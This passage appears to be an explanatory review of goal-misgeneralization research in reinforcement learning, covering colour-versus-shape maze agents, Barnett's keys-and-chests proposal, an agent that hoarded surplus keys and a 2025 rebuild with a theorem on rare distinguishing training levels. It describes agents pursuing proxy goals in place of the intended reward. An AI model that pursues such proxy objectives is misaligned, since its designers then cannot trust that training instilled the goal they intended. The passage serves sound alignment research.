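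To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Many agents had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels, and those that had a preference split roughly evenly between the two lines. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. They conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape comes at least partly from which channel a network uses, and that this is arbitrary.

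One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both shape and colour. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one colour channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents divided about evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected no colour-versus-shape split in this group and couldn't explain it. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experiment with a few dozen agents would probably have missed this behaviour.

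Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general about shape, and they expect more complex agents to have a real preference.

### Shape ahead of colour

Newer agents did seem to have a preference, mostly for shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) made 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, making 108 agents in total. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or a shape that no agent had been rewarded for reaching.

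Brown and Young first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to call preferences. For each agent, they gave every object a score that works like a chess rating, so the gap between two scores predicts how often the agent reaches one object before the other. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. Training hadn't required this consistency, since it rewarded reaching one goal at a time and placed no constraint on choices between unfamiliar objects.

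On average, shape influenced these choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Agents trained on black goals mostly chose by shape. With red goals, whether colour or shape had more influence depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

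Brown and Young also fitted a mathematical model that reproduces this reversal. In simplified form, suppose an agent starts out valuing nothing and trains on a goal with colour $c$ and shape $s$. The value it comes to place on feature $i$ is then proportional to

$$M_{i,c} + M_{i,s},$$

where $M_{i,j}$ is a fitted number for how much training on feature $j$ raises the value of feature $i$. A feature's effect on itself is 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. The effects between red and the two relevant shapes are small: −0.4 for the cross and +0.4 for the diamond. After training on a red cross, red gets 4.5 − 0.4 = 4.1 and the cross gets 8.9 − 0.4 = 8.5, so about two thirds of the goal's value goes to its shape. After training on a red diamond, red gets 4.9 and the diamond 3.9, so colour comes out ahead.

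All these agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each with a single seed. The seed mattered a lot in the 5 by 5 mazes, so the contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent could be partly due to luck, and the averages over many agents are more reliable.

Image size may partly explain why agents mostly followed colour in 2021 and shape in 2026. In the largest of the original mazes, a line or a gem was at most a few pixels, while every square in Brown and Young's mazes is 16 pixels wide. But the shapes were also visible in the original 5 by 5 mazes, and most of those agents still went to the yellow gem over the red line. The networks, colours and backgrounds also differed, and neither team varied these one at a time across both set-ups. Brown and Young attribute their result to their use of a convolutional network,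 a kind that earlier research had found to sort images by shape more than by colour. However, the earlier maze agents also had convolutional networks, though of a different design. It seems unlikely that even small maze agents share a general preference for colour or shape.

### The 2019 guesses

Langosco and colleagues ended their paper by asking which proxies agents are most likely to learn. Hubinger had guessed in 2019 that agents favour proxies that are easier to optimize and simpler to specify in terms of the input. Koch and colleagues point out that the correct objective in the corner maze was already simple in terms of the input, since the cheese is a distinctive patch of pixels. Ease of optimizing better explains why the agent went to the corner instead, because going to the same corner every time is arguably less work than finding the cheese and planning a new route to it. But Koch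 and colleagues offered their version of this explanation as a hypothesis, and they didn't measure how hard each objective is to learn.

The colour results support the guess about simple inputs, provided that "simple" means simple for the network. A person looking at the yellow line would list "yellow" and "line" as the likely proxies, and probably wouldn't think of "bright in the green channel". This is a problem for the kind of experiment Hubinger wanted, in which the likely proxies are obvious enough to test one by one. Simplicity also doesn't predict which proxy an agent will learn when two are equally simple. The red and green channels are equally simple for a yellow line on black, and which one the agent followed depended on the seed. The weak influence of black also fits the guess, since a colour shared with the walls is a poor way to pick out a goal.

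Brown and Young found by measurement that crosses count for more than diamonds, which no one could have predicted from anything written in 2019. When they fitted a model to their measurements of agents with only one training goal, it predicted the choices of agents with two goals much better than a uniform guess did.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that an agent might pursue proxies early in training and come to track the real reward later. Brown and Young's two-goal agents provide some indirect evidence about this. Agents that had learned to value a feature of their first goal still valued it after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked that feature. This makes sense because the second set of mazes in this part of the experiment contained only the new goal, and an agent loses no reward by valuing an object that isn't there. When the two goals shared a feature, agents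 came to value that feature more, and they valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they would have without the overlap. An objective learned early can therefore interfere with learning a later one. The evidence is indirect because Brown and Young changed the reward between the two stages, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a single reward throughout.

These mazes leave several guesses untested. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposed changing the size of the network to see whether the proxy changes, but none of the maze experiments did that. The mazes also can't test the guess about denser proxies, for the same reason the imagined mazes can't.

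## The keys-and-chests proposal

In the maze experiments, the proxy and the reward come at the same moment, once per episode. In September 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed an environment that separates them. The agent picks up keys, which give no reward, and uses them to open chests, which do. Barnett was responding to Hubinger, who had called a few days earlier for a demonstration in a real trained agent, and he wanted the smallest environment that could provide a convincing one.

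### The rules and the test

The agent moves around a grid with walls. When it steps onto a square with a key, it picks up the key, and it can carry any number of keys. When it steps onto a square with a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest, which uses up both. Any key opens any chest. Without a key, the agent can walk across a chest's square as if it were empty floor. Only opening a chest earns reward.

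Barnett wanted the training grids to have far more chests than keys. He hoped that the agent would then learn a simple proxy objective: to collect as many keys as possible. It would hardly need to look for chests, because it would nearly always run into one on its way to the next key. He also suggested limiting the length of training episodes so that the agent would almost never run out of keys.

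The test grids reverse the proportions, with many keys and few chests. An agent that has learned to collect keys would then spend its time gathering keys it can't use. Like Hubinger, Barnett wanted the test maze to be much larger than any training maze. An agent that gathers many keys there but opens few or no chests can clearly still navigate.

Barnett proposed comparing the trained agent with two scripted agents, whose behaviour a programmer writes by hand. One would follow the best strategy for collecting keys, and the other the best strategy for opening chests. He would be confident that the trained agent had learned the proxy if it behaved more like the key collector, though it is harder to say how much such a resemblance can establish about an agent's goal.

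### Why scarcity matters

Suppose the agent can reach $k$ keys and $c$ chests and has plenty of time. Each opening uses up one key and one chest, so the most chests it can open is

$$\min(k, c).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built this world with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. With those numbers, and a reward of 1 per chest, the best possible scores are:

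| Grid | Best score | With one more key | With one more chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The best score is 3 in both grids, limited by the number of keys in training and the number of chests in the test. In the training grid, every key is worth a reward and seven chests are surplus. In the test grid, seven keys are surplus. Going after every key therefore works very well in training but is mostly wasted effort in the test.

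A rough calculation also supports Barnett's claim that the agent would keep running into chests. If a grid has 100 open squares with chests placed at random, and the walk to the next key crosses 15 of those squares, the chance of crossing at least one chest is about 82 per cent with 10 chests and about 39 per cent with 3. Missing a chest in training also does little harm, since the agent keeps the key and can use it on a later walk.

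The same calculation suggests that Barnett overstated the failure when he wrote that the agent would collect keys in the test without getting any reward. Chests open automatically when an agent with a key steps on them, so a key collector whose route covers half of the open squares would open about half of the chests by accident. In a small maze with a generous time limit, it might even open all three, though later than it could have. The failure is much easier to see in a large maze with a short episode, because the agent has to choose how to spend its time.

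### What training leaves open

An agent that cares only about chests would also collect keys in the training grid. It can't open a chest without a key, and keys are scarce, so it should head for the next key and open a chest along the way. An agent that cares only about keys would do the same. An observer who sees either agent hurry towards keys in training therefore learns very little about whether keys are its final aim or just a means. In the test grid, the agent that cares about chests should stop at three keys.

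The match is looser than in the red door maze, where both formulas gave the same score in every episode. Langosco and colleagues point out that, unlike in their other environments, the proxy in the keys-and-chests world is only imperfectly correlated with the reward in training. For example, an agent that cares only about keys has nothing left to do after it collects the last one. If it has used its first two keys and is holding the third, it has earned 2 out of a possible 3, and it will earn the last reward only if it happens to wander onto a chest. A loss of up to a third of the reward is a strong signal, and training would probably correct this behavior.

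Barnett's limit on episode length deals with this problem. If time usually runs out while there are still keys to collect, the agent rarely loses much reward by pursuing only keys. Without the limit, a pure key collector would fit the training reward rather poorly.

### Valuing both keys and chests

Rohin Shah described an objective that doesn't have this weakness. Commenting on Hubinger's proposal, he wrote that the easiest failure to produce would probably be one where the agent has to do X in order to do Y, only Y earns reward, and the agent learns to value both. If X later becomes much easier, the agent does X and ignores Y. After reading Barnett's post, Shah added that the keys-and-chests world was basically an example of this.

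Suppose the agent values each key and each opened chest at 1. In the training grid, the best outcome by its own values is to collect 3 keys and open 3 chests, for a total of 6. This also earns the full training reward of 3. The agent still has a reason to find a chest after collecting the last key, so valuing keys barely reduces its training reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of mixed proxy and describe levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately non-distinguishing.

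With unlimited time, the agent that values both keys and chests would also open every chest in the test grid, because its highest possible total of 13 includes all three chests. It would only take longer. But suppose each agent has time for just eight stops. An agent that values only chests needs six, three for keys and three for chests, and earns 3. The agent that values both earns 8 whether it collects eight keys or collects five keys and opens three chests. Because there are so many keys, the nearest object will usually be a key, and this agent may well run out of time with chests still unopened.

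A small value placed on a means can do much more damage than this, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent waits in the first state, which gives no reward, until it gets a chance to move on. The second state is the means. It gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. The third state is the end, which gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the first state.

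If the end gives a reward of 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, one full cycle takes 102 steps and yields 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the means, the cycle yields 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means yields 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this faulty reward will stay at the means forever and get a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible in this world.

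Marklund and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent being able to revisit a means often but not the end it serves. The test grid has a mild form of both features, since chests are few and another key is usually close by. The training grid doesn't, because there is nearly always a chest near the next key. The comparison is loose, because an agent can collect each key only once and loses only time by collecting a surplus one. Marklund and colleagues also analyse reward functions that are wrong, whereas Barnett's reward is correct and the question is what a network learns from it. Their arithmetic carries over only if the network maximizes an objective that includes keys.

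### Side-effect or instrumental?

Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished two ways an agent's own objective can be aligned with the training reward, and illustrated both with a cleaning robot.

In side-effect alignment, pursuing the agent's objective directly raises the training reward. One example is a robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. Later it finds that it can scatter the dust back onto the floor and sweep again.

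In instrumental alignment, the causation is reversed, and the agent earns the training reward as a means to its own objective. This time the robot's objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, but when the robot later comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

Hubinger and colleagues put both cases into one causal diagram. An objective is pseudo-aligned only if, during training, some $X$ raises both the agent's objective and the training reward. If $X$ is the agent's objective, the result is side-effect alignment. If $X$ is the training reward, the result is instrumental alignment. Otherwise $X$ is a common cause of the two, and the agent pursues $X$ to advance its own objective while the reward rises as a by-product.

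Key collecting is a side-effect case because picking up a key makes it possible to open a chest, so more keys lead to more reward. Opening a chest uses up a key, so opening more chests can't lead to more keys. Under the formula $\min(k, c)$, each of the three keys in the training grid adds a reward, but in the test grid keys after the third add none.

Langosco and colleagues nevertheless list key collecting under "instrumental goals", because keys are only useful for opening chests. The two labels don't conflict, because Langosco and colleagues mean that the agent's goal is a means to the reward, while Hubinger and colleagues mean that the reward is a means to the agent's goal. A designer could try to produce an example of Hubinger and colleagues' sense by putting a gold coin in every chest, in the hope that the agent comes to want coins. The agent would then open chests to get the coins,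 and in a test maze with coins lying on the floor it might ignore the chests.

The distinction can be hard to draw even in the original example. Hubinger later gave a version in which the robot wants dirt in its dustpan, and Shah was puzzled, because putting dirt in the dustpan seems to be what makes the room clean. His confusion is understandable because a single action clears the floor and fills the dustpan, so the direction of causation depends on how one divides that action into causes and effects. The keys-and-chests example avoids this difficulty because the agent picks up a key in one place and later opens a chest in another.

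The distinction mattered to Hubinger because he expected side-effect cases to appear first. In his view, an instrumental case requires an agent that can look ahead and work out that earning the reward will get it something else. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* had asked whether anyone could reproduce the cleaning-robot examples in gridworlds, or train an instrumentally pseudo-aligned model at all. Barnett's world might reproduce the sweeping-robot example, but it offers no way to produce the robot that vacuums the plant.

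### Keys and calories

Barnett considered his proposal's resemblance to human appetite a bonus. Calories were scarce for our ancestors and are now plentiful in many places, yet people still crave them, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to reproduce. The agent would likewise keep collecting keys after they stopped being useful. One reader compared the chests to sunlight and in-person company, which were once abundant and are now often scarce. Many people miss them but don't put much effort into getting them.

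The analogy holds for scarcity. Our ancestors were often short of food, so more of it helped them have surviving children, in roughly the way that more keys help an agent in the training grid, where keys are scarce. Langosco and colleagues also use food as an example of a proxy, and cite Singh and colleagues' finding that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy reward.

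The guess that agents favour denser proxies could apply in Barnett's world, unlike in the mazes. An agent must pick up at least one key for every chest it opens. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn to pursue keys partly because they are less sparse than chests. But the training code gives no reward for collecting a key, so the agent doesn't get the more frequent feedback that Singh's agents could.

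The analogy with human evolution is weakest on what the learner can perceive. Hubinger and colleagues note that early humans couldn't have inferred the existence of DNA from their senses. To care directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed an inborn model of genes, while a desire for food could rely on things they could see and taste. The agent in the grid can see a chest as plainly as a key, and it gets the reward at the moment it opens a chest. The limit on perception that favored appetite in humans is therefore absent from the grid, so an agent that pursued surplus keys would in this respect be more surprising than a person who overeats.

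### How much the agent can see

One commenter on Barnett's post predicted that the result would depend on how much of the grid the agent sees. If it sees the whole grid, it can more easily discover the good general strategy of going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest. This strategy works in both kinds of grid and would open all three chests in the test, though it isn't always the fastest route, for example when two keys lie side by side.

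The commenter expected a different result if the agent could see only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it and had some memory of where it had been, so that it had to explore. Picking up every key in sight would work very well in training as long as the layout never let the agent reach two keys without seeing a chest in between, because it would use each key before finding the next. In the test grid, the same habit would lead the agent to collect the keys it could see instead of looking for chests, though it would probably still open a chest that came into view.

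This is a sensible argument about which habits training would reward, and it doesn't require the agent to want keys. The commenter suggested testing both views. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents see the whole 15 by 15 grid and some still overvalue keys, so the failure doesn't require a narrow view. A narrow view might still make it more common or more severe.

### Too simple a policy?

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought Barnett's environment was one of the best suggestions so far, and said it might work even without the maze. But he wasn't sure that key collecting would count as evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was too simple. An agent following a rule such as "step towards the nearest key" would collect many keys without searching through possible plans.

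Barnett replied that this was why he wanted the comparison with scripted agents. That comparison could provide strong evidence that the agent had failed to learn the intended behaviour, which was Barnett's main concern. It doesn't resolve Mikulik's doubt, because a simple rule and an internal planner could both produce behaviour like the scripted key collector's.

Another commenter asked why it mattered whether the agent searched internally, since the failure would be dangerous either way. Mikulik agreed that the demonstration would be valuable as an example of inner alignment failure. His only point was that an agent that fails this way isn't necessarily a mesa-optimizer. He expected some philosophical disagreement about the result but favoured building the environment anyway, since people would then have a concrete agent to disagree about.

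## The agent that collected keys it did not need

Koch and colleagues built Barnett's world in 2021 and trained an agent in it. A revised version of their paper, with Lauro Langosco as first author, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept gathering them, much as Barnett had hoped. Neither version of the paper includes the numbers needed to work out how much this hurt the agent's score.

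### From stealing a gem to opening chests

Koch and colleagues started with Heist, one of the Procgen games. According to Procgen's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the player in the original game has to reach a gem behind coloured locks, and each lock needs a key of the same colour. Icons in the top right corner of the screen show which keys the player is carrying. Koch and colleagues replaced the gem and the locks with chests that follow Barnett's rules, and kept the icons.

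The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Barnett had wanted a greater imbalance. By the earlier rough calculation, the chance of meeting a chest on the way to the next key falls from about 82 per cent with 10 chests to about 63 per cent with 6. An agent trained with fewer chests, such as 3 keys and 6 chests, would therefore often have to make a detour to find one, and would be less likely to learn to ignore chests altogether.

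The agent received the game as images and learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. It trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an average of about 2,000 steps per level. Training took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. The discount factor was 0.999, so a slow agent lost very little reward.

The network had no memory and chose each move from the current image alone, so the icons in the corner were its only direct sign that it was carrying a key.

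Koch and colleagues give the ratio of keys to chests but not the number of each. They also don't state the time limit or how much of the maze the agent could see. A reply to Barnett's post had predicted that an agent with a narrow view would be more likely to hoard keys, but without this detail it is impossible to say whether the experiment tested a narrow view or a wide one.

### All the keys before the last chest

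In the key-rich mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Koch and colleagues put this slightly more strongly in a picture caption, where they say the agent routinely collects all the keys before opening any remaining chests. The two descriptions differ only if more than one chest is left.

Either way, the result is milder than Barnett's prediction that the agent would get no reward. This agent opened chests, and it usually seems to have come back for the last one.

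Koch and colleagues sum up what the agent had learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They intend this description to help predict its behaviour, and others fit too, such as "collect all the keys, then open all the chests".

Keys can be less sparse than chests, as Langosco and colleagues suggest, mainly early in training. An agent that still moves more or less at random will pick up keys more often than it opens chests, since it needs a key to open a chest. Once it plays well in the chest-rich mazes, it opens one chest for every key.

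The reward function gives nothing for a key, but PPO can reinforce picking one up before any chest opens. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a part of the network that predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a move more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted, either because it earns reward or because it raises the critic's prediction. In the training mazes, a key nearly always leads to a chest. Once the critic has learned this, its prediction rises when the agent unexpectedly gets a key, and the policy becomes more likely to make such moves.

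The training settings suggest that this route could matter. PPO has a parameter, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on the critic. A reward directly reinforces a move made $n$ steps earlier with a weight of

$$(\gamma\lambda)^n = (0.999 \times 0.95)^n,$$

which is about 0.59 after 10 steps and only 0.07 after 50. If the nearest chest is 50 steps from the key, most of the credit for picking up the key has to come through the critic.

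This would explain why the agent learned to pursue keys, which it had to do anyway, but not why it hoarded them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so there was always a chest left for the next key, and the network never needed to make its pursuit of keys depend on how many chests remained.

Langosco and colleagues could have tested part of this account with a method they used on CoinRun, the Procgen game in which their agent learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. They compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, and found that the coin made no discernible difference. A similar test in the keys-and-chests world could add a key to images with many chests and to images with none. If the critic's prediction rose by as much in both cases, the critic would be assigning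 value to a key even when there was nothing to open. The CoinRun experiment also showed that the policy doesn't always follow the critic, so the result would be a clue to the agent's behaviour but not a full explanation.

### The keys in the corner

The agent occasionally tried to collect the icons of the keys it was already carrying, and kept trying for the rest of the episode while one or more chests stayed shut.

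The agent's convolutional network helps explain this mistake. It applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of the image, so a detector that responds to a key in the maze will probably also respond to a key icon in the corner. Later layers can learn to treat the corner differently, and training would have encouraged this, since an agent that chased icons in the mazes with many chests would have missed out on chests.

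But training would have given the network little practice with a full inventory. An agent in a chest-rich maze can usually use a key soon after finding it, so it rarely carries several at once. When it has picked up the last key, it typically sees one or two key icons and plenty of chests. In a key-rich maze, it may see a whole row of icons and a single chest at the far end.

The lack of memory could explain why the agent kept trying. If it is stuck against a wall near the icons, it receives almost the same image at every step and has no record of its earlier attempts, so it keeps assigning similar probabilities to the same moves. A network with memory could learn to try something else after a few failed attempts, though it might not.

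The episode is hard to classify, but it makes sense to count it as both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization. The agent mistakes a picture of a key for a key, which is an error of perception, and heads for something it can never reach. But an agent that pursued only chests would have no reason to head for another key while already carrying one. The perceptual error matters only because the agent's moves depend so heavily on keys, and it turns a mild preference for keys into a complete loss of the remaining reward.

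### What a detour costs

Hoarding by itself is surprisingly cheap. Suppose that a test maze has two chests, each worth a reward of 1. A direct agent opens them at steps 10 and 20, while a hoarder collects all the keys first and opens them at steps 50 and 60. With the discount factor from the experiment, their returns are

$$0.999^{10} + 0.999^{20} \approx 1.970$$

and

$$0.999^{50} + 0.999^{60} \approx 1.893.$$

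The hoarder loses about 4 per cent of its discounted return. Each reward arrives 40 steps late, which multiplies it by $0.999^{40} \approx 0.961$, so the percentage would be the same with any number of chests. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same delay would reduce the return by about 33 per cent.

The loss from the behaviour Koch and colleagues describe may be less than 4 per cent, because in their main account the agent delays opening only the last chest. If it opens the first chest at step 10 and the second at step 60, the return is about 1.932, a loss of 2 per cent. With more chests, the loss is a smaller share of the total return.

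Without discounting, and with enough time to finish, collecting the extra keys doesn't lower the score, because both agents open two chests and score 2. Koch and colleagues note that collecting the extra keys doesn't benefit the agent's actual return and would reduce its time-discounted return, but they don't calculate by how much.

A time limit can make hoarding reduce the agent's return far more. If the episode ends at step 55, the hoarder opens one chest and the direct agent still opens both. If it ends at step 40, the hoarder gets no reward. An agent that takes the same route through the same maze can therefore lose none, 4 per cent or all of its return, depending mostly on a time limit that Koch and colleagues don't report.

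Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization includes low reward. An agent that opens every chest 40 steps late is pursuing something other than chests for part of the episode, but few people would call 96 per cent of the possible return low. The definition fits better when time runs out or the agent gets stuck on the icons, because it then leaves chests unopened. So whether the reward counts as low depends heavily on the time limit and on behaviour that Koch and colleagues say happened only occasionally.

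Training could also have difficulty correcting the habit, because collecting extra keys loses the agent little reward. If designers added mazes with many keys and generous time limits, an agent with this habit would still collect nearly all the reward, so training would only weakly favour opening the chests sooner.

### Much lower than what?

The only numerical evidence about the agent's performance is a graph of its average return during training, with one curve for the chest-rich training mazes and another for the key-rich test mazes. Langosco and colleagues write in the caption that the test reward is "much lower" than the training reward.

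Delay can't plausibly account for a large gap. If the graph shows undiscounted return, delay doesn't lower it as long as the agent finishes. If it shows discounted return, every chest would have to be opened about 693 steps late to halve the total. Occasional trouble with the icons wouldn't explain a large gap either. If there are 4 chests and the agent leaves one shut in one episode out of ten, its average falls from 4 to 3.9. For the average to fall to 2, the agent would have to leave two chests shut in a typical episode, which is hard to reconcile with the written description of an agent that gathers the keys and then opens the last chest.

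One possible explanation is that the best achievable score was also lower in the test mazes. The maximum is the number of keys or of chests, whichever is smaller, and reversing a ratio of two to one doesn't fix that number. Starting from training mazes with 4 keys and 8 chests, a designer could reverse the ratio in several ways:

| What stays the same | Test maze | Best score in training | Best score in the test |
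|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of objects | 8 keys, 4 chests | 4 | 4 |
| Number of keys | 4 keys, 2 chests | 4 | 2 |
| Number of chests | 16 keys, 8 chests | 4 | 8 |

The training and test reward curves are directly comparable only if a perfect agent would score the same in both settings. If the number of keys stayed the same, a perfect agent would score half as much in the test as in training, so the graph would show a much lower test reward even for an agent that did not seek surplus keys. If the number of chests stayed the same, a perfect agent would score twice as much in the test, and a lower test curve would be a more serious failure than it looks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided the problem in their rebuild by swapping the numbers of keys and chests, which kept the maximum score the same.

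It isn't clear from Koch and colleagues' published description which of these designs they used, so the gap between the curves can't be read as a measure of hoarding. The gap may partly reflect a lower maximum, chests the agent had no time to reach, episodes lost to the icons, and ordinary navigation failures, which would be capability failures.

The score of an agent that moves at random would also be a useful lower reference point. Such an agent will pick up some keys and open some chests by luck, so the trained agent's score means more if it is well above that level. For the ordinary Heist game, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) includes the score of a player that moves uniformly at random on the same levels as the trained agents. It also tests the trained agents under two rules for choosing actions. That check would be useful here too, because an agent that samples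 its moves from the policy's probabilities may eventually wander away from the icons, whereas one that always takes the most probable move could stay there until time runs out.

### Counting the surplus keys

The written description is better evidence of hoarding than the graph is, because it reports what the agent did with the keys. But although Langosco and colleagues counted how often their maze agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, they give no count of the episodes in which this agent collected every key first, and they say only that it "occasionally" chased the icons. They also describe a single agent. The random seed made a large difference to what agents learned in the small colour-and-shape mazes, so another agent with the same training might have hoarded much more or hardly at all.

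Counting keys wouldn't be quite enough to show hoarding, because an agent picks up every key it steps on. With twice as many keys as chests, even a direct agent will pick up some surplus keys on its way to a chest. The evidence for hoarding is that the agent goes out of its way for surplus keys, and judging this requires an estimate of how many keys a direct agent would have collected in the same mazes.

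Shah and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a very similar habit. In their gridworld, the agent earns reward by collecting apples while monsters chase it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters by step 25, so shields were useless for most of a long episode.

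Shah and colleagues compared the agent trained on short episodes with a random agent and with one trained on episodes of 200 steps. The short-episode agent collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agent. These comparisons let them place its apparent goal in the middle of a spectrum, since it moved some way towards fewer shields and more apples but not as far as the agent trained on long episodes. The published results are not enough to place the key collector on a similar spectrum. A natural comparison would be an agent trained on key-rich mazes from the start, which would show roughly how many chests a trained network can open there and how many surplus keys it collects along the way.

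Neither version of the paper reports Barnett's proposed comparison with a scripted key collector and a scripted chest opener, and nobody seems to have published it since. The nearest thing is in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' rebuild, where a graph algorithm calculates the highest possible return for each level. They used this to help select training levels, whereas Barnett wanted to see which scripted agent the trained one resembled.

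An experimenter could compare the agents in a maze with 6 keys and 3 chests by recording how many keys each one is carrying just before it opens the last chest. An agent that had collected all 6 keys would have used 2 and be carrying 4. One that had collected only the keys it needed would be carrying 1. The scripted chest opener would show how far accidental pickups raise that number above 1 in typical mazes. A trained agent that regularly carried more keys than the scripted one would be hoarding.

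## Training with a few key-rich levels

The agent that Koch and colleagues trained in 2021 saw no key-rich mazes until it was tested. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the keys-and-chests world in 2025 and mixed key-rich levels into the training set to find out how many it takes to stop an agent from overvaluing keys. The share ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained some agents on no key-rich levels and others on only key-rich levels. The latter provide a reference point that the 2021 experiment lacked.

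### The rebuilt world

Each level is a 13 by 13 grid of squares. A program turns each square into a wall with 25 per cent probability, then puts the agent, the keys and the chests on open squares at random. Key-poor levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The episode ends after 128 steps, or sooner if the agent opens its third chest. Walls sometimes cut off a key or a chest, so even a perfect agent would average fewer than three chests per episode.

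The network receives the whole level as five grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the agent, the unopened chests, the uncollected keys and the keys the agent is carrying. The separate grid for carried keys makes the agent much less likely to chase keys it already has, as the 2021 agent sometimes did. Because the agent sees the whole level, these experiments can't test the prediction that a narrow view would encourage hoarding. *jaxgmg*, a code library that includes this environment, lists partially observable versions as a planned feature.

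A training run of 400 million steps took about an hour on one graphics processor, whereas the 2021 agent needed about 30 hours for 200 million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could therefore train five agents with different random seeds for each setting, so their averages depend less on luck than results from a single agent do.

### What an agent that values keys would do

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest modelling the proxy objective as a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. They use this reward only to describe how an agent that values both would behave, and never train an agent on it. Such an agent ranges from an almost pure key collector when $\eta$ is near 0 to an almost pure chest opener when $\eta$ is near 1.

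An agent that values keys even slightly can end up hoarding them, because opening the third chest ends the episode. Suppose that $\eta = 0.99$, so a chest is worth 99 times as much as a key. The agent is about to open its last chest, but it could first collect the seven surplus keys on a round trip of 40 steps. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, opening the chest now is worth 0.99. Making the trip first is worth about 1.02, with 0.07 from the keys and 0.95 from the delayed chest. An agent that maximized this proxy would make the trip, even though it reduces the discounted training reward by about 0.04.

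Levels with keys and chests are harder to classify than mazes with cheese in the corner, because the best order for collecting things depends on small differences in timing. Suppose that an agent in a key-poor level is carrying a key, with a chest and another key each three steps away in opposite directions. Ignoring what happens afterwards, the training reward favours opening the chest first, while the proxy favours fetching the key first if $\eta$ is below 0.5. The level is therefore distinguishing by the strict definition. But fetching the key first delays the chest by only six steps and reduces the training reward by about 0.006, so the level is approximately non-distinguishing.

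Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by how many keys and chests they contain. This classification is also approximate, because in some key-rich levels all the keys lie on the best route through the chests, so collecting every key requires no detour.

### Why a rare failure can survive training

A short argument shows why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$, and suppose that returns always lie between 0 and 1. Now take a policy $\tilde\pi$ that follows the proxy everywhere. On a non-distinguishing level it earns as much as the best policy $\pi^*$, and on a distinguishing level it loses at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$:

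$$V^{R}(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - V^{R}(\tilde\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.01, so if the best policy averages 0.90 in training, the policy that always follows the proxy averages at least 0.89. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may end with this policy, even though it gets every distinguishing level wrong.

The theorem that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove adds what happens later. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far short of the best average return training may stop, and let $\beta$ be the share of distinguishing levels in the mix $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ that the agent meets after training. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then at least one policy that training might produce is optimal for the proxy on the later levels and satisfies

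$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C,$$

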